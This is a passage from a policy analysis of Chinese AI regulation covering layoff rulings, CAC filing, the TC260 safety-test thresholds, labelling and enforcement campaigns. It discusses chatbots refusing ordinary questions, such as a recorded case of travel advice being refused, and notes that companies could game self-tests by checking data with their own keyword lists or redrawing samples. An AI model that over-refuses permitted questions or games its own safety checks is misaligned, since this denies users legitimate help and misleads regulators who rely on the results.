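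The Guangzhou case was closer. Wei had worked as a graphic designer for three years when his company brought in an AI drawing tool, abolished his post and paid him about 41,000 yuan. Arbitrators sided with the company, but two courts then ruled for Wei and awarded him about 35,000 yuan more, China Youth Daily reported in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (2026). The company still employed designers for complete projects, but had not offered Wei that work or trained him for it. The appeal judge, Chen Shiyuan, said a "major change" must be unforeseeable and outside the company's control. Chen also accepted that companies may legitimately upgrade with AI.

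These rulings make replacing workers more expensive but do not forbid it. All three workers won compensation, but none got their old job back, and in Wei's case the extra sum was small enough that a company might just pay it. The Labour Contract Law also has a separate procedure for mass layoffs, which allows them for reasons including "major technological innovation" if the company has first tried changing workers' contracts. None of the three cases tested that procedure.

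Caixin called the rulings a significant precedent. They are influential, but they have little legal force as precedent. The table compares the rulings with the main official statements on AI and jobs.

| Date | Text or case | What it adds on jobs | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Warns of a large fall in demand for traditional labour | No |
| Dec 2025 | Beijing arbitration | Adopting AI is the employer's choice and risk | On the parties only |
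| March 2026 | Government work report | Calls for measures to promote employment as AI develops | No; sets policy |
| April 2026 | Hangzhou ruling | A replacement job must be a reasonable offer | On the parties only |
| July 2026 | Plan by the labour ministry, NDRC and others | Calls for a system to assess AI's effect on jobs | Directs officials, not employers |
| July 2026 | Guangzhou ruling | The employer must genuinely discuss other posts | On the parties only |
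| Oct 2026 | State Council opinions | Calls for risk assessments, notice and help for workers | Directs officials; only "encourages" companies |

The 2025 safety framework expanded the previous year's brief and ambiguous reference to employment (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). The July plan also aims to steer innovation towards uses of AI that create jobs (National Business Daily, *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系*, 2026).

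The October opinions, from the State Council's General Office, go further. They told officials to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers, and to be cautious about how far and how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries. They encouraged companies to try a "buffer period", warning affected workers in advance and helping them change jobs. Officials reviewing AI projects in fields with controlled market access must also assess the risk to employment if the effect could be large. A robotaxi service that needs a permit would very likely qualify, although the clause names no industry.

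### A looser category

The rules on economic harm are less settled than those on the other three kinds of risk. Political content has a list of banned topics, data has two statutes and gaming has exact time limits, while the economic rules come from many laws and often depend on words such as "unreasonable" and "moderate". The CAC shares this area with the market regulator, the labour ministry, the police and the courts. Sheehan and Singer describe labour as a supplementary concern in China's binding AI rules, which have been driven mainly by political content.

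The continuity claim is strong for prices, false advertising and fraud, where old prohibitions cover a new method. It is weaker for jobs, because the relevant older law is employment law, which the CAC has little to do with. According to Xinhua's summary, the October opinions assign coordination to the labour and planning authorities. Even so, the opinions are not a clear break, because they impose no binding duty on AI companies.

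The government's interest in growth also doesn't reliably predict whether a rule will be strict or lenient. Officials can argue that a ban on price discrimination supports growth because customers who trust online shops spend more, and that fault liability supports it because developers remain free to experiment. In its October opinions, the State Council called for both faster adoption of AI and caution about its effect on workers. So far the government has been firmer about specific dishonest or dangerous practices, such as fake celebrities and impossible delivery times, than about job losses from AI working as intended.

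The State Council could tighten its jobs policy without a new AI law. The risk assessments will probably be enforced before the buffer period is, because an agency that already issues permits can delay a project, while a compulsory buffer period would need new labour rules.

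## Getting an AI service approved: filing, testing and labels

The procedure that Chinese law calls filing (备案, *beian*) lets the CAC block a chatbot before its public release, though the name suggests little more than handing in paperwork. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) class the system as pre-market approval, because a company that does not complete its filing may be unable to launch and can face a fine or removal from app stores. They compare it with Britain's register of government algorithms, in which departments describe their own systems and no regulator checks the entries.

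In the earlier example, a Shanghai company wanted to train on its users' chats. It now wants to open its general chatbot to the public.

### Does the service need to file?

Only services with public-opinion or mobilisation capacity have to file and complete a security assessment. The phrase comes from rules that the CAC and the police ministry issued for online services in November 2018. Those rules covered forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and livestreaming, plus any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. Operators had to assess how they verified users' identities, kept logs and handled illegal posts, then submit a report.

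Pi and colleagues find that in practice filing applies to every AI service open to the public, wherever its developer is based. This includes chatbots, which fit the description above poorly because their users talk to software and cannot rally anyone through it. The AI rules do not define the criterion, and Qi expected in 2023 that it would be read this broadly. The argument that a private answer matters less than a public post has evidently not narrowed the range of services that must file.

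The company therefore has to file, and the work involved depends on whose model it uses. A company with its own model files with the national CAC through the local office. An app that directly calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler local registration (登记), according to the CAC's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

### Checking the training data

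The measures require companies to assess security but set no pass mark. The standards committee, TC260, set the pass marks in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued this standard, which CSET translated as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

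The "T" in the standard's number means it is formally voluntary, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft it, including Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei. A police research institute also helped.

The Shanghai company starts by randomly sampling each of its sources, such as a website or a purchased dataset. If more than 5 per cent of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from it. The company samples again after collection, then filters everything it has kept. Finally, people check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 per cent of them must be clean. Software also checks at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be clean. A website with 4.5 per cent bad material can therefore pass the first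 check, but the company must clean the material before training on it.

The software check is easier to pass than its higher threshold suggests, because a company can filter its data with a keyword list and then test the result with the same list, which will find very little. Having people read 4,000 items is a more independent check, but those items are a tiny share of a large model's training data.

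The 2025 standard applies both checks separately to text, images, audio and video, so a company that trains on all four now needs people to check 16,000 items. The standard is much stricter about personal information. Inspectors look at 4,000 random items, and the company fails if even one contains personal information without consent or another legal basis. A company that trains on pages from the open web would struggle to meet this rule as written. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new models.

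These checks grew out of the way platforms screen posts. TC260-003 defined illegal and unhealthy information by reference to the 2019 content provisions. The 2025 standard drops that reference and uses its own list of risks. It also omits the ban on companies training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules, although such material would still have to pass the content checks.

### Testing the answers

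Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, including subversion, separatism, obscenity and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to specialised services such as medical advice. The list omits addiction, but a separate clause requires a service suitable for minors to let guardians set limits.

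The company then builds a keyword library and three banks of test questions. One bank tests whether the model's answers contain any of the risks. Another contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer.

| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | 31 | 31 |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000, updated weekly | Same |
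| Questions for testing answers | At least 2,000, updated monthly | Same, but must cover every language and medium the service offers |
| Questions for testing refusals | At least 500 to refuse and 500 to answer | Same, but must cover every language and medium |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items, 96% clean | 4,000 items of each medium, 96% clean |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the total, 98% clean | 10% of each medium, 98% clean |
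| Answers checked by people | 1,000 questions, 90% clean | Same |
| Answers checked by software | 1,000 questions by keyword and 1,000 by classifier, 90% clean each | 1,000 questions by either or both methods, 90% clean |
| Questions to refuse | 300 asked, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | 300 asked, at most 5% refused | Same |

The thresholds themselves hardly changed between the two documents, but their status changed more. The 90 per cent pass rate for answers is now in the main text of the standard, while the sizes of the banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference".

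The pass rate gives an answer that leaks a trade secret the same weight as one that calls for the overthrow of the state. Only 50 of the 2,000 questions have to be about subversion. With that minimum, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model could get all 25 wrong and still pass with up to 75 other failures. In the refusal test, at least 20 of the 500 forbidden questions must be about subversion. With that minimum, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model could answer all 12 and still pass because the test allows 15 failures.

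A model that gave one bad answer in ten about Tiananmen would be very unlikely to be approved. Local CAC offices run their own tests during filing, and the CAC's audits have also covered sensitive questions. The published figures are better understood as a minimum for the company's own report than as the error rate the CAC will accept on such questions.

### A model that refuses too much

The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, geography, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The test includes them because the easiest way to make a chatbot safe is to have it refuse anything that sounds sensitive. Pan and Xu recorded DeepSeek refusing to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, which is the sort of mistake these questions could catch.

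Suppose the Shanghai company tests a cautious first version of its chatbot, fails, loosens the filter and tests again.

| Test | Needed to pass | First version | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, checked by people | 900 of 1,000 | 940: pass | 925: pass |
| Clean answers, checked by software | 900 of 1,000 | 955: pass | 938: pass |
| Forbidden questions refused | At least 285 of 300 | 294: pass | 281: fail |
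| Ordinary questions refused | At most 15 of 300 | 27: fail | 12: pass |

The first version gives acceptable answers and refuses 98 per cent of the forbidden questions, but it also refuses 9 per cent of the ordinary ones. The looser filter refuses few enough ordinary questions but lets through too many forbidden ones. The company has to make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart, which takes more work than changing the filter's threshold.

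Both versions fail the 2025 standard's whole section on output safety, because a model must meet every requirement in it. TC260-003 instead allowed a company with some failures to report that it "partially" met the requirements, explain what it had tried and describe how it would fix the rest.

With a sample of 300 questions, a model whose true refusal rate on ordinary questions is 7 per cent would still pass by chance about one time in ten. TC260-003 allows a company to assess itself, and a company that draws its own sample could draw another after a bad result.

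### Filing with the CAC

The company must now make two filings. The algorithm filing, which dates from the 2022 algorithm provisions, describes what a service does and how it could affect users. The model filing came with the generative AI measures and covers the model itself, including its training data and safety tests.

Companies file their algorithms entirely online. According to Pi and colleagues, they submit documents that include a business licence, identity papers for the legal representative and the person responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment and a security self-assessment. The CAC provides different self-assessment templates for seven types of algorithm, from recommendation feeds to generative AI. Companies must also report their monthly active users and their protections for young people.

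For the model filing, the company also submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It then meets officials from the local CAC office, who may test the model and ask for changes several times. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for this part of the process. The CAC probably has the most influence over a model at this stage, and almost none of what happens is public.

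Both filings developed from the police filings of 1994 and the website licences and filings of 2000. The website rules are now part of the AI procedure, because an AI company must include its website licence or record number in its algorithm filing. TC260-003 also requires three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment.

Qi explains that a company may legally file its algorithm up to ten days after launch. But some app stores will not list a new app without a filing number, according to Pi and colleagues, so a company that relies on this grace period may have nowhere to distribute its product.

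Under the deep synthesis provisions, companies that supply AI technology to other firms must file if they have public-opinion or mobilisation capacity, in addition to the services that use their technology, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). TC260-003 also required anyone building on another company's foundation model to choose one that had completed filing. The 2025 standard omits this requirement, but that probably makes little difference, since the simpler local registration is open only to apps that use filed models.

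Once the chatbot has its number, the company must display the number and the model's name prominently in the app or on its product page. It has ten working days to report any change to the information it filed.

### Visible and hidden labels

The chatbot's output must also carry two kinds of label, under measures the CAC issued in March 2025 with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025.

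A visible label is one that people can see or hear. In a chatbot, it can be a notice beside the text. An image has words on the picture, a video has them on its opening frame and near the player, and an audio clip has a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm. A hidden label is stored in the file's metadata, which software reads but most people never see. It records that AI made the content, along with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

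Platforms that carry the content must check for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no label but the uploader says that AI made it, they mark it as possibly AI-made. If there is no label and the uploader says nothing, but the platform detects signs of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-made.

For example, a user of the Shanghai chatbot makes a picture of a flooded street and posts it on a social network. The network reads the metadata and adds a notice. If the user posts a screenshot instead, the metadata is gone. The network then has to rely on the user to disclose that AI made the picture, or on its own detection software, so the system works best when users are not trying to deceive anyone.

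A user with a good reason, such as an advertiser designing a poster, can ask for a file without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling, and must keep a record for at least six months.

The visible label extends a duty from the deep synthesis provisions. The hidden label resembles real-name registration because it identifies the company behind a file, and the company's records may then identify the user. Companies now have to show in their filings how they will label content, so regulators did not need a separate procedure for checking labels.

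### After the launch

Once people are using the chatbot, the company has to screen what they type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and provide a channel for complaints. It must also assess the model again after an important update, much as the 2018 rules required of websites that made major changes.

TC260-003 required companies to take measures, such as suspending service, against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets companies choose the number, as long as they announce it. Real-name registration makes suspension more effective because it makes it harder for suspended users to open new accounts.

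The duty to report incidents goes back to the 1994 regulation. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide on grading and responding to security incidents in generative AI services, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025).

The 2025 standard also adds a section on models that run on a phone or another device, where the provider cannot monitor every conversation. The device must screen the model's answers itself, keep safety logs and update its keyword list when it connects to the internet. Seven phone-based services completed filing in July and August 2026. In November, Apple completed a filing that extended Apple Intelligence to its tablets and laptops, according to a headline from the business news outlet Yicai.

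### What the filing numbers show

The number of filings has grown every year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the CAC's November notice gives the latest totals.

| Period | New filings | Total filings | New local registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 up to the end of 2024 |
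| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 |

Filings rose from 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), to 133 in September and October. Local registrations grew even faster. There were 68 in May and June, compared with 120 filings, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations overtook filings in July and August and reached 224 in September and October. More of the new services now seem to be apps built on existing models.

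Only one of the September and October filings was for a human-like interactive service, the category that the AI companion measures have covered since July. The low number may mean that companies were staying out of the business, were still preparing their assessments or had filed their apps earlier as ordinary chatbots.

The figures for the algorithm registry are easy to confuse with those for filed generative AI services, but the registry is much larger. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, more than nine times the number of filed services at the time. About 87 per cent of the algorithms involved generative AI. Three-quarters of the organisations had registered just one algorithm, while Tencent had registered 33 and ByteDance 23. DeepSeek had registered two, the first in June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous.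 Readers can therefore use the registry to learn early that a company is active, but they could not have judged from its short public entries how good DeepSeek's model would be.

Neither list is strong evidence of compliance. The CAC names the services that completed filing, but doesn't publish how many it turned down, how many gave up or how long the process took. Filings could rise because officials have become more lenient, companies have become better at the tests or more companies are applying. Some companies also have a financial reason to apply, because Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

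The public entries also leave out the test results and self-assessments. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, and they doubt whether the authorities have the capacity to check it all. A filing number shows that a company completed the procedure at a particular time. The model may have changed since then, and so may the ways people misuse it.

### Campaigns and penalties

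The CAC relies heavily on campaigns to supervise services that are already running. In each campaign, its local offices and the large platforms focus on a list of problems for a few months, and the CAC then publishes totals and examples. It has run such campaigns against many kinds of online content under the name *Qinglang* (清朗, "clear and bright").

In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of its campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. The first stage of the 2026 campaign covered more than 14,000 products and 6 million items, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. By 2 September, the second stage had removed another 5.61 million items and dealt with 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, Xinhua reported.

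Most of the second-stage examples involved people who used AI rather than companies that make it. Users had rewritten classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with lurid new plots, faked disaster scenes, put celebrities' faces on vulgar dances and made disturbing cartoons for children. Others promoted software that runs fake accounts. Only one of the seven groups of cases concerned AI products themselves, in this case chatbot characters with pornographic or otherwise harmful content. Penalties for companies that refused to fix the problems included warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure.

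None of the seven groups was explicitly about political speech, although political speech comes first among the 31 risks. Companies may already block political content well enough that few cases arise. The CAC may also prefer not to publicize failures, since describing a forbidden answer would spread it. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to what the CAC cares about most, though they give a better idea of what it wants the public to see it doing.

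Enforcement now covers labels too. In February 2026 the CAC cracked down on false information spread without AI labels, according to the newsletter's February issue. The CAC has also acted against well-known products, including ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI. In November it announced that platforms had removed 47,000 items and dealt with 3,961 accounts over AI impersonations of public figures. Some accounts used cloned voices to sell goods, and others spread a false story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, Xinhua reported.

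Platforms do much of this work. During the 2026 campaign, companies such as Douyin, Weibo and Bilibili expanded their databases of faces, voices and banned material. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo retested samples of the apps in their stores. App stores are a useful point of control for the CAC because a few companies can keep thousands of unfiled apps away from most users.

Campaign totals are even harder to interpret than filing numbers. The 2026 campaign dealt with four times as many products in its first stage as the 2025 campaign, which could reflect more violations, more inspectors or better detection software. The CAC does not say how many products its offices checked, so outsiders cannot work out what share broke the rules. It also hides parts of most names, so researchers cannot find out whether an app listed as "N**t" had completed filing.

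A forecaster would learn much more from the share of filed services that fail a later inspection, which would show whether approval predicts good behaviour, and from penalty records that name the company, the rule and the amount, as the CAC did with DiDi. Without this information, the timing and targets of campaigns are more informative than the totals. The 2026 campaign's focus on impersonation, children and unlabelled fakes shows where local offices were putting their effort, whatever the true number of violations.

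## How a concern becomes a rule, and the signs to watch

Campaigns show how the CAC enforces existing rules. To anticipate a new rule, a forecaster has to look at what happens before the CAC publishes a draft. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, reconstructed what happened before the drafts of the algorithm provisions and the deep synthesis provisions. The first public warnings came almost five years before the algorithm draft and almost three years before the deep synthesis draft.

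### Working backwards from a finished rule

Sheehan starts with the final text, splits it into terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for the people who first raised each one. For example, the title of the algorithm provisions contains the unusual phrase "algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐). Searching old state newspapers for that phrase leads back to a quarrel over a single news app.

Sheehan sorts the influences on a rule into four layers. The first is real-world events that create a problem, such as a new product or a scandal. The second is party ideology, including Xi Jinping's own views, which affects whether officials see the event as a problem and what kind of problem they see. In the third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over what to do. In the fourth, party and state agencies draft the rule and bargain over it. An issue can move back and forth between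 these layers, and the order varies.

Xi played a smaller role than many foreigners assume, at least in the rules up to 2023. Sheehan found that Xi set general goals, such as a 2018 call for AI to be safe and controllable, but found no sign that Xi directed the details. State media did not credit Xi with the rules, and they lack the uncompromising character of policies he controlled closely, such as the Covid lockdowns. Forecasters will therefore find most of the useful evidence in the expert debate and the bureaucracy.

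### Toutiao and the algorithm provisions

By 2016 Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose stories for each reader, was China's most popular news app. That year Xi demanded that official media serve the party. In December Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's owner, ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, answered Zhang without naming the app, arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

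The newspaper's attacks became more direct in 2017. In July it ran a commentary, "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", which China Media Project translated. Its website then published an article a day from 18 to 20 September. The three articles complained that vulgar content was spreading because algorithms had replaced editors, that readers were trapped in "information cocoons", and that apps like Toutiao harmed creators and infringed copyright. The last one called on the government to improve its regulations. The party also had its own reason to worry. In *Arguing with Robots*, Laskai recalls a Chinese friend saying that Toutiao's biggest appeal was that it filtered out state media.

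Officials punished the company before they wrote a rule. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and for running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao replaced its default feed of social news with one promoting the party's "new era". The three-week suspension from app stores followed in April 2018. Caixin Global's *Four News Apps Removed Amid Tightening Content Crackdown* (2018) reported that regulators suspended three other news apps at the same time, some for only a few days. Zhang had said sixteen months earlier that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief, but on 11 April he published an apology, also translated by China Media Project, and promised to strengthen that role and to increase the company's content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

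The CAC's content provisions of December 2019 set the first binding rule on recommendation. They required platforms to use their recommendation systems to promote approved content and to adjust trending lists by hand. The provisions were only a stopgap on algorithms, because they did not explain what users' right to "make selections" meant in practice.

A year later, the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms in its outline on building a law-based society. The CAC published draft provisions on 27 August 2021, approved the final text on 16 November and signed it with three other agencies on 31 December. The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022 and gave users a definite right to switch off personalised recommendations.

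### Face-swapping and the deep synthesis provisions

In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" replaced the actress Athena Chu's face with that of another actress, Yang Mi, in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and the user removed it within two days and apologised.

In April, legislators revising the draft Civil Code added a ban on using technology to distort a person's image or imitate a voice. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator, told China Daily that some authorities had warned of harm to national security as well as to people's rights over their own portraits. WilmerHale's *China’s Draft Civil Code to Extend Privacy Protection* (2019) describes the relevant part of the code as still a draft in late August, and NPC Observer reports that the complete code went to the legislature's 2020 session for final review. Sheehan therefore appears to be mistaken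 in writing that the legislature adopted the change in June 2019. Legislators responded to the video within two months, but the ban did not become law for more than a year.

On 30 August 2019 the company Momo launched Zao, an app that let people put their faces into film clips. Within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and users were complaining about its privacy terms. The industry ministry summoned Momo and told it to follow the data rules and revise its user agreement, according to China Daily's *Experts* (2019).

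That November, the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued a rule on online audio and video. It banned the use of deep learning, the technique behind deepfakes, to create fake news and required conspicuous labels on fabricated recordings. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a hurried response to Zao, because the text was vague about which apps it covered and how they should label content.

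The Central Committee's December 2020 outline also called for rules on "deepfakes". The CAC published a draft on 28 January 2022 and signed the final version with the industry and police ministries on 25 November. The final version, which does not use the word "deepfake", took effect on 10 January 2023.

### How companies and foreign ideas changed the result

The new name, "deep synthesis", came from Tencent, which owned film, video and games businesses that could use AI-made media. In May 2020 its research institute published a report proposing the term, arguing that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all such media deepfakes. The report also urged governments not to rush into regulation. State media had never used the term before the report. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied the CAC to adopt it or officials picked it up from the wider debate.

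Tencent's report may have led to a broader rule than the company wanted. Chinese regulators had been concerned mainly with face-swapping, but the report's term, "deep synthesis", also covers AI-written text and image enhancement, and so did the final provisions. The CAC may have been planning a broad rule anyway. If it was not, the report widened the rule's scope as well as giving it a milder name.

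Foreign ideas were important too. State media's first article on deepfakes, in August 2018, was about an American military research project for detecting fake videos. The 2017 attacks on Toutiao used the term "information cocoon", which *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, attributes to the American law professor Cass Sunstein. It also says that people outside China had already proposed algorithm audits and an off switch, although the big foreign internet companies had not adopted them.

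The algorithm registry has two possible origins. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, proposed a registry in 2016 after the scandal over medical advertisements on Baidu. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted on the algorithm provisions pointed to New York City's list of algorithms its agencies use. That list helps citizens oversee their government, while China's registry mainly helps the government oversee companies. A forecaster can look to foreign proposals for tools that Chinese experts may suggest, but should expect regulators to change whom those tools control.

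Ordinary people also influence the rules, and not only through scandals. In *State, Society, and Market*, Chen and Xu argue that limits on children's gaming and AI use came mostly from parents' demands and had little to do with fear for the party's survival. They offer fairly little direct evidence of what parents wanted, but if they are right, a forecaster who watches only for threats to the party will miss such rules.

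### How long each stage took

The table gives the time between stages for four AI rules, rounded to whole months.

| Rule | Public warning | Warning to draft | Draft to final | Final to in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm provisions | *People's Daily* editorial, December 2016 | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| Deep synthesis provisions | Viral video, February 2019 | 35 | 10 | 2 |
| Generative AI measures | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
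| AI companion measures | Safety framework, September 2025 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The time from warning to draft seems to have fallen sharply, and some of that drop is probably real. The CAC spent 2019 and 2020 learning about algorithms and deepfakes, and the pandemic delayed its work in early 2020. By 2023 it already had a registry, a group of advisers and two earlier texts to build on.

But these figures depend heavily on which event counts as the warning, and anyone who knows the outcome can usually find an earlier one. The AI companion measures took three months counting from the safety framework, but 32 months counting from April 2023, when the companion app Glow disappeared from app stores.

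The time from draft to final version is more reliable because both dates are exact. It ranged from three to ten months for these four rules, though it can be longer. The facial recognition rules were still a draft in February 2024, when Sheehan listed them among China's AI regulations, and the final version came out in March 2025.

CAC drafts tend to survive partly because much of the bargaining happens before publication. The CAC bureau that writes a draft sends it to the agency's other bureaus and then to other ministries, so any of them with a serious objection has usually had a chance to raise it before the public sees the draft. More than a hundred outside experts may contribute to a single rule. The ministries see the text again after the public comments.

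### Six signs to watch

**Repeated terms in state media.** Between 2014 and 2016, state media mentioned "algorithmic recommendation" about once every two months, usually in passing. Mentions increased in late 2016, and more of the articles discussed risks. The increase was a good sign of what would be regulated, but it came more than four years before the draft provisions, so it was little help in predicting when.

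The sign fails if regulators change their vocabulary. Before May 2020, a search for "deep synthesis" would have found nothing. A broad search can also mislead. In July 2017, between the *People's Daily* attacks, the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI, so a search for "artificial intelligence" would have found many enthusiastic articles. State media also publish some articles to justify decisions officials have already made. The most useful articles criticise a particular use of AI and ask for new rules, as the last of the September 2017 series did.

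**Summonses of companies.** Officials summoned Toutiao in December 2017, two years before the first stopgap rule on algorithms, but summoned Momo only about two months before the rule on audio and video. The official reason for a summons is a poor guide to what the rule will contain. The industry ministry criticised Momo over data protection, but the rule was about fake news and labels. Similarly, officials acted against AI companion apps over sexual content before the CAC wrote a rule on emotional dependence.

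Years may also pass between a punishment and a rule. Laskai reports that censors shut down two chatbots in August 2017 after one called the party's politics corrupt and the other told users its dream was to go to America. The CAC did not publish a rule written mainly for chatbots until April 2023, after ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

**Expert committees.** In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which a think tank under the industry ministry leads in practice, to set up a technical committee. The committee chose three subjects: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and the use of AI to detect illegal content. Draft rules on algorithms followed after about two and a half years, and draft rules on deepfakes after about three. The work on illegal content was meant to produce detection tools and technical standards, so the choice of a subject did not always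 mean a new regulation was coming.

The committee's documents also gave clues about what the rules would contain. It drafted a pledge in which companies promised to respect users' right to choose, well before the algorithm provisions gave users a way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. In September 2023 the alliance founded another committee, on AI safety and security, under the same leader, Shi Lin. Its subject is much broader, so it is harder to say which rule would count as a result of its work.

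The ministry behind a committee also matters. An expert committee connected to the science ministry issued AI principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, but the ministry signed neither the algorithm provisions nor the deep synthesis provisions.

**Calls for standards** usually come after the CAC has decided to regulate, so they help predict a rule's details more than whether there will be a rule. They are also coming earlier in the process. TC260 published its tests for chatbots months after the generative AI measures, while the labelling standard took effect on the same day as the labelling measures. Singer and Sheehan report that the call for standards on AI companions came while the CAC was still revising the draft, but anyone who took it as a sign that there would be clear thresholds by the time the measures took effect was wrong.

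The September 2025 safety framework came earlier in the process and covered far more risks. It listed dependence on human-like AI above loss of control, according to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, and the draft rules on AI companions followed three months later. But the framework's warning about jobs had not led to any binding duty on AI companies by October 2026, so a risk's inclusion in such a long list is not enough to predict a rule without other signs.

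**Stopgap rules** have been the best guide to what a later rule contains. The algorithm provisions kept the 2019 requirement to adjust trending lists, and the deep synthesis provisions kept the earlier labeling requirement. DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) also links the algorithm provisions' ban on algorithm-made fake news to the 2019 rule on audio and video. Drafts of the fuller rules came 20 months after the stopgap rule on algorithms and 26 months after the one on deepfakes.

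Stopgap rules are a less reliable guide to the scope of later rules. Little in a rule about audio and video suggested that its successor would cover text. Even a carefully prepared rule can turn out to be a stopgap. The deep synthesis provisions technically covered chatbots, but the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after signing them.

**A new co-signing ministry** can bring new content to a rule, as the market regulator probably did with the monopoly clause in the algorithm provisions. Co-signers also show which agencies may help enforce the rule, but this sign comes late because their names often appear only on the final text. The list of signatories also doesn't reflect all of a rule's important content. The labour ministry did not sign the algorithm provisions, even though they include protections for delivery riders.

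The draft offers an earlier clue, because the CAC bureau that collects the comments probably wrote it. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law seems to have drafted the algorithm and deep synthesis provisions, while the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau seems to have written the generative AI draft. In 2023 Sheehan suggested that the science ministry might gain influence because the generative AI draft regulated how companies train models. The ministry co-signed the final generative AI measures, but it did not sign the AI companion measures in 2026.

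### Concerns that led nowhere

The main weakness of working backwards is that it starts with rules the government adopted. Sheehan shows that a press campaign against Toutiao came before the algorithm provisions, but not how many similar campaigns were not followed by a rule. Without that number, a forecaster who sees a new series of critical articles in the *People's Daily* cannot say whether the chance of a rule is 20 per cent or 80 per cent. Both of Sheehan's cases also come from the CAC and began with online content, so the signs may be less reliable for industrial or military AI.

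Even in the successful cases, some concerns did not become rules. The September 2017 articles raised concerns about copyright as well as vulgar content and information cocoons, but the algorithm provisions have no article on copyright. The August 2021 draft barred platforms from using discriminatory or biased tags to describe their users, but the final version dropped this ban, according to DigiChina.

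Official plans can mislead too. The Central Committee's 2020 outline came about nine months before the algorithm draft and fourteen months before the deep synthesis draft, so it looked like a very good sign of coming rules. But in June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law, and China still has not passed one, though Sheehan expected it to do so in the years ahead.

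A fairer test would start from a past date and list every AI concern that met a fixed standard, such as three critical articles in the *People's Daily* and a company summons within a year. It would then count how many of those concerns led to a binding rule within three years. The result would depend heavily on the deadline and on what counts as a rule. The Toutiao case, for example, would count only because of the December 2019 stopgap, since the algorithm provisions came more than four years after the September 2017 articles.

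## Judging how strict a rule will be

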